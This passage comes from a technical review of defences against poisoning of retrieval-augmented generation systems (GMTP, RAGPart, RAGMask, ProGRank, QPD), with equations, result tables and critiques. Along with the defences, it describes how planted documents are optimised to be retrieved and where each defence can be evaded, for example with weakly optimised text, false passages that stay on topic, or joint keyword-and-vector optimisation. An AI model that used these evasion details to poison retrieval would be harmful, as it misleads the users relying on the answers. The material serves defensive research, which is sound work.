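where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. A large value means that a small change to that token would change the similarity a great deal. GMTP selects up to ten tokens with the largest values, hides each in turn, and has BERT estimate the probability of the original token from the surrounding text. The document's score is the average of the five lowest probabilities.

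The defender sets the threshold at a tenth of the average score for known relevant documents. With DPR on Natural Questions, that average was 22.5%, so the threshold was 2.25%. If a document's five least predictable tokens have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%, its score is their average, 15.2%, and GMTP keeps it. If an attacker had optimised those tokens for similarity alone, all five might have probabilities far below 1%, and GMTP would remove the document.

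In the tests, the average probability across all the selected tokens was above 40% in genuine documents and below 15% in poisoned ones. For the five least predictable tokens, it was at least 13.9% in genuine documents and at most 0.6% in poisoned ones. Documents from adversarial decoding, which often got past the perplexity filter, were nearly as easy to separate from genuine ones as gibberish was. Kim and colleagues suggest that optimizing for similarity leaves unlikely tokens in the text even when the attack also rewards readability.

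GMTP removed at least 98.7% of the PoisonedRAG documents that the retrievers returned and every Phantom document. It wrongly removed between 2.3% and 5.1% of genuine documents, but ordinary searches sometimes suffered a larger loss. With Contriever-ms and no attack, GMTP lowered nDCG@10, a measure of how high the relevant documents rank, from 0.515 to 0.386 on MS MARCO, a loss of 25%. The loss was 14% on HotpotQA and 7% on Natural Questions. A relevant document often matches a query through a rare name or number, and such tokens are hard for a language model to predict.

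Checking ten documents with GMTP takes one gradient calculation per document and up to 100 BERT predictions in total. Kim and colleagues measured this to be about 20% faster than their perplexity filter. GMTP requires access to the retriever's gradients, so it cannot directly protect a system that uses embeddings bought from a company.

Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP against any attack designed to evade it. In the closest test, they gave PoisonedRAG fewer tokens to optimise. The table shows the results for DPR on Natural Questions, where the attack had planted 1,000 documents for 200 queries. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

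| Optimised tokens per document | Planted documents retrieved | Removed by GMTP | Left in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 50.4% | about 140 |
| 5 | 571 | 96.3% | about 21 |
| 10 | 678 | 99.9% | about 1 |
| 30 | 773 | 100% | 0 |

More optimisation helps the attacker when there is no defence, but with GMTP in place, more of the attacker's documents stay in the results when they are only weakly optimised. The false passages in PoisonedRAG are already about the query's topic, so many rank high with hardly any manipulation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may miss unoptimised text that is false or biased.

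### RAGPart and RAGMask: does the similarity survive cutting the document up?

Pathmanathan and colleagues built two defences on the idea that a genuine document is relevant throughout, while an adversarial one may rank highly because of a small part. One of them, RAGPart, splits every document into five fragments and embeds each separately. It then averages the embeddings of every set of three fragments, which gives ten vectors per document. The system searches each of the ten collections of vectors and returns the documents that appear most often in the results.

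Suppose a manipulated fragment has an inner product of 0.9 with the query, and the other four fragments of the same document score 0.1. An average of three fragments then scores 0.37 if it includes the manipulated one and 0.1 if it does not. A genuine document whose fragments all score 0.5 ranks above it in all ten searches. RAGPart can average fragments without ruining ordinary retrieval because an excerpt's embedding tends to be close to the full document's, and Contriever's training directly encourages this.

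RAGPart also has a partial guarantee, which assumes that a set with only one manipulated fragment is harmless. If an attacker manipulates two of the five fragments, only three of the ten sets contain both, so the genuine documents win the vote. If the attacker manipulates three, seven of the ten sets contain at least two, and the guarantee fails.

For each query, RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs, hides one short stretch of each document at a time, and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by at least a set amount $\delta$, RAGMask deletes it. RAGMask then ranks the shortened documents again.

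The researchers tested both defences on four retrievers against HotFlip, HotFlip with its tokens scattered through the document, documents with the query inserted, and AdvRAGgen. RAGPart kept every attack's success rate at or below 14%, and RAGMask at or below 9%. The table gives the AdvRAGgen results on Natural Questions and how often the system found at least one relevant document without an attack.

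| Retriever | Attack success, no defence | With RAGPart | With RAGMask | Relevant document found, no defence | With RAGPart | With RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91% | 6% | 8% | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 79% | 3% | 8% | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 81% | 7% | 4% | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE-large | 70% | 5% | 7% | 69% | 49% | 59% |

With RAGPart, the loss on ordinary searches ranges from 18 to 37 percentage points, though Pathmanathan and colleagues describe it as small. On ANCE, two thirds of the searches that had succeeded without RAGPart failed with it. RAGPart and RAGMask change the ranking instead of labelling documents, so they have no false positive rate, and the loss on ordinary searches is the closest equivalent. RAGMask's two sets of figures come from different settings, because it hid ten tokens at a time in the attack tests and only one in the tests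 of ordinary retrieval.

A separate experiment on FiQA with ten-token masks measured both attack success and retrieval quality. Without a defence, AdvRAGgen succeeded 95% of the time and the system found a relevant document for 74% of queries.

| Similarity drop that triggers deletion, $\delta$ | Attack success | Relevant document found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 74% |
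| 0.5 | 57% | 74% |

At its strictest setting, the defence stopped most attacks but lowered ordinary retrieval performance by eight percentage points. A looser setting avoided almost all of that loss, but the attack succeeded four times as often. The last row is hard to explain. Hiding ten tokens should seldom lower the similarity by 0.5, so RAGMask should delete almost nothing and the attack should succeed nearly as often as it does without a defence.

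RAGPart does most of its computation in advance but needs ten search indexes instead of one. RAGMask needs no extra index, but it has to repeat its computation for each query, and checking 20 documents of 200 tokens each, ten tokens at a time, takes 400 encoder runs.

Pathmanathan and colleagues designed AdvRAGgen as a hard test, but did not optimise it against either defence. They argue that an attack on RAGPart would need a fragment with an unusually long vector, which a defender could detect. They also ran HotFlip for longer against multilingual E5. This raised its success rate from 16% to 90% without a defence, but the rate was at most 2% with one. Neither defence can stop a false document that is on topic throughout, such as a page that answers a geography question with the wrong country. They leave such documents to defences at the answering stage, because a retriever ranks documents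 by relevance and has no information about whether they are true.

### ProGRank: is the match stable under small disturbances?

In *ProGRank*, Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026) look for a similar fragility inside the retriever. They disturb each query and passage 20 times by hiding random tokens and switching off random parts of the network. Each time, they compute the gradient of the query-passage similarity with respect to the parameters of one small layer. They expect these gradients to vary more when a passage owes its rank to a few optimised tokens, because some disturbances remove those tokens' effect and others do not.

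Writing $g_r$ for the gradient in run $r$ of $R$, they measure agreement by

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r \right\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

For two gradients of equal length, the value is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. ProGRank lowers a passage's score when agreement is low and adds a further penalty based on the runs that deviate most.

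The penalties are meant to fall mainly on high-scoring passages, since only those can enter the results. The published formula barely achieves this, because it multiplies the penalty by a sigmoid of the difference between the passage's cosine similarity and a reference similarity. A passage 0.3 above the reference gets a weight of 0.57, and one 0.3 below it gets 0.43.

Yin and colleagues compared ProGRank with three other defences against PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and LIAR-RAG, which all optimise tokens by gradient. GRADA reorders passages using a graph of how they relate, and RAGuard regenerates the answer with one document left out at a time. The table gives the average share of answers that a language-model judge attributed to the attack.

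| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 75.6% | 89.1% | n/a |
| GRADA | 8.1% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 2.1% | 9.3% | 6.9% | 14.6 |
| RAGuard | 37.7% | 30.7% | 38.5% | 118.2 |
| ProGRank | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7 |
| ProGRank, adaptive attack | 1.6% | 3.4% | 1.9% | n/a |

The last row makes ProGRank unusual, because Yin and colleagues also built attacks to evade their own defence, which succeeded less than 4% of the time on average. This is better evidence of robustness than a test on existing attacks, but the same team designed both the defence and the attacks, and a more determined attacker might do better.

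ProGRank was also tested on small pools, with only 50 genuine passages per query plus the planted ones. A real system would first need an ordinary search to find the candidates. None of the three attacks aims for readable text, so it remains uncertain whether the gradients would also vary for a fluent document that matches the query throughout. ProGRank reorders passages without rejecting any, so it has no false positive rate. On unpoisoned collections, it lowered answer quality on HotpotQA, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.440 to 0.304. Answers also got slightly worse on MS MARCO but improved on Natural Questions.

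### QPD: which queries retrieve the document?

GMTP, RAGMask and ProGRank all examine one query and document at a time. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, instead compares how often different kinds of query retrieve the same document. His measure, query pattern differential (QPD), is

$$\mathrm{QPD}(d) = \frac{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d)}{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d) + f_{\text{benign}}(d)}$$

where $f$ is how often sensitive or ordinary queries retrieve document $d$. The defender decides which queries count as sensitive. A document that nine sensitive queries and one ordinary query retrieve scores 0.9, and a score near 1 is a warning sign. An honest page about a sensitive subject can score just as high.

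Thornton's attack plants pairs of documents, one harmless-looking and one carrying harmful instructions. It changes at most 15% of the tokens and keeps GPT-2 perplexity below 100. He tested QPD on Wikipedia articles from FEVER and posts from a computer security question-and-answer site.

| | FEVER | Security posts |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the collection | 96,561 | 67,941 |
| Best F1 score for QPD | 0.632 | 0.171 |
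| Planted documents caught at a 0.01% false positive rate | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| False alarms per day | 9.7 | 6.8 |

The F1 score combines the share of planted documents caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. QPD did much worse on the security posts, where many genuine documents also answer sensitive questions. Of the four detectors Thornton compared, it still had the highest F1 score on both collections. The score of a detector for rare keywords fell from 0.400 on FEVER to 0.010 on the security posts.

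The detection rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few planted documents. The daily alarm count is the false positive rate times the size of the collection, which is correct only if the system checks each document once a day. The FEVER result is puzzling because ordinary queries retrieved its planted documents very often, which should have lowered their QPD.

QPD needs only a log of past queries and their results, so it takes very little computation and works on any retriever. But it cannot flag a document until someone has retrieved that document. Thornton did not test an attack designed to evade QPD.

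Thornton tested adaptive attacks on hybrid retrieval, which adds a BM25 keyword score to the vector similarity. With vectors alone, both planted documents reached the top five in 38% of 50 attacks on the security posts. Adding BM25 lowered this to zero, and inserting keywords into the documents did not help the attacker. But when he optimised the documents for both scores together, both reached the results in all 25 attacks.

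Thornton reports that this joint attack succeeded 20% to 44% of the time and concludes that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks much harder. Those figures count only attacks in which ordinary queries seldom retrieved the planted documents. By the same standard, the original attack on vectors alone succeeded only 6% of the time. However, the joint attack was tested on a sample of only 2,000 documents, which made it easier, so the comparison cannot show how well hybrid retrieval protects against an attacker who prepares for it.

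### Rare documents and false alarms

Like perplexity filters, these detectors have to find very rare documents without raising too many false alarms. Suppose a collection of one million documents contains ten poisoned ones, and a filter catches 80% of poisoned documents with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags eight of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent documents. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the collection is poisoned, the share of alarms that are correct is

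$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Here that is 8 in about 10,008, or one correct alarm in 1,250. Catching all ten documents would hardly help, because there would still be about 1,000 false alarms for each correct one.

Lowering the false positive rate matters far more. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only eight documents in the whole collection, a rate of 0.0008%. QPD's rate of 0.01% would produce 100 false alarms. If it also caught two thirds of the poisoned documents, as it did on FEVER, about one alarm in 16 would be correct, and a person could check that many alarms. Detection would be harder still against ADMIT, which needs only about one planted passage per million for each claim.

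Detectors that check only search results also flag far more genuine documents than poisoned ones when poisoning is rare, but their mistakes do less harm. Suppose a system answers 10,000 queries with ten documents each, and ten of those 100,000 results are poisoned. A detector like GMTP, with a detection rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 4%, would remove nearly all ten, plus about 4,000 genuine results. Nobody has to review those removals, and the documents stay in the collection for other queries. The average query loses 0.4 of its ten results, and the system can replace them with the next-ranked ones. This matters little if several documents answer the question, but a user may get no answer if the detector removes the only one that does.
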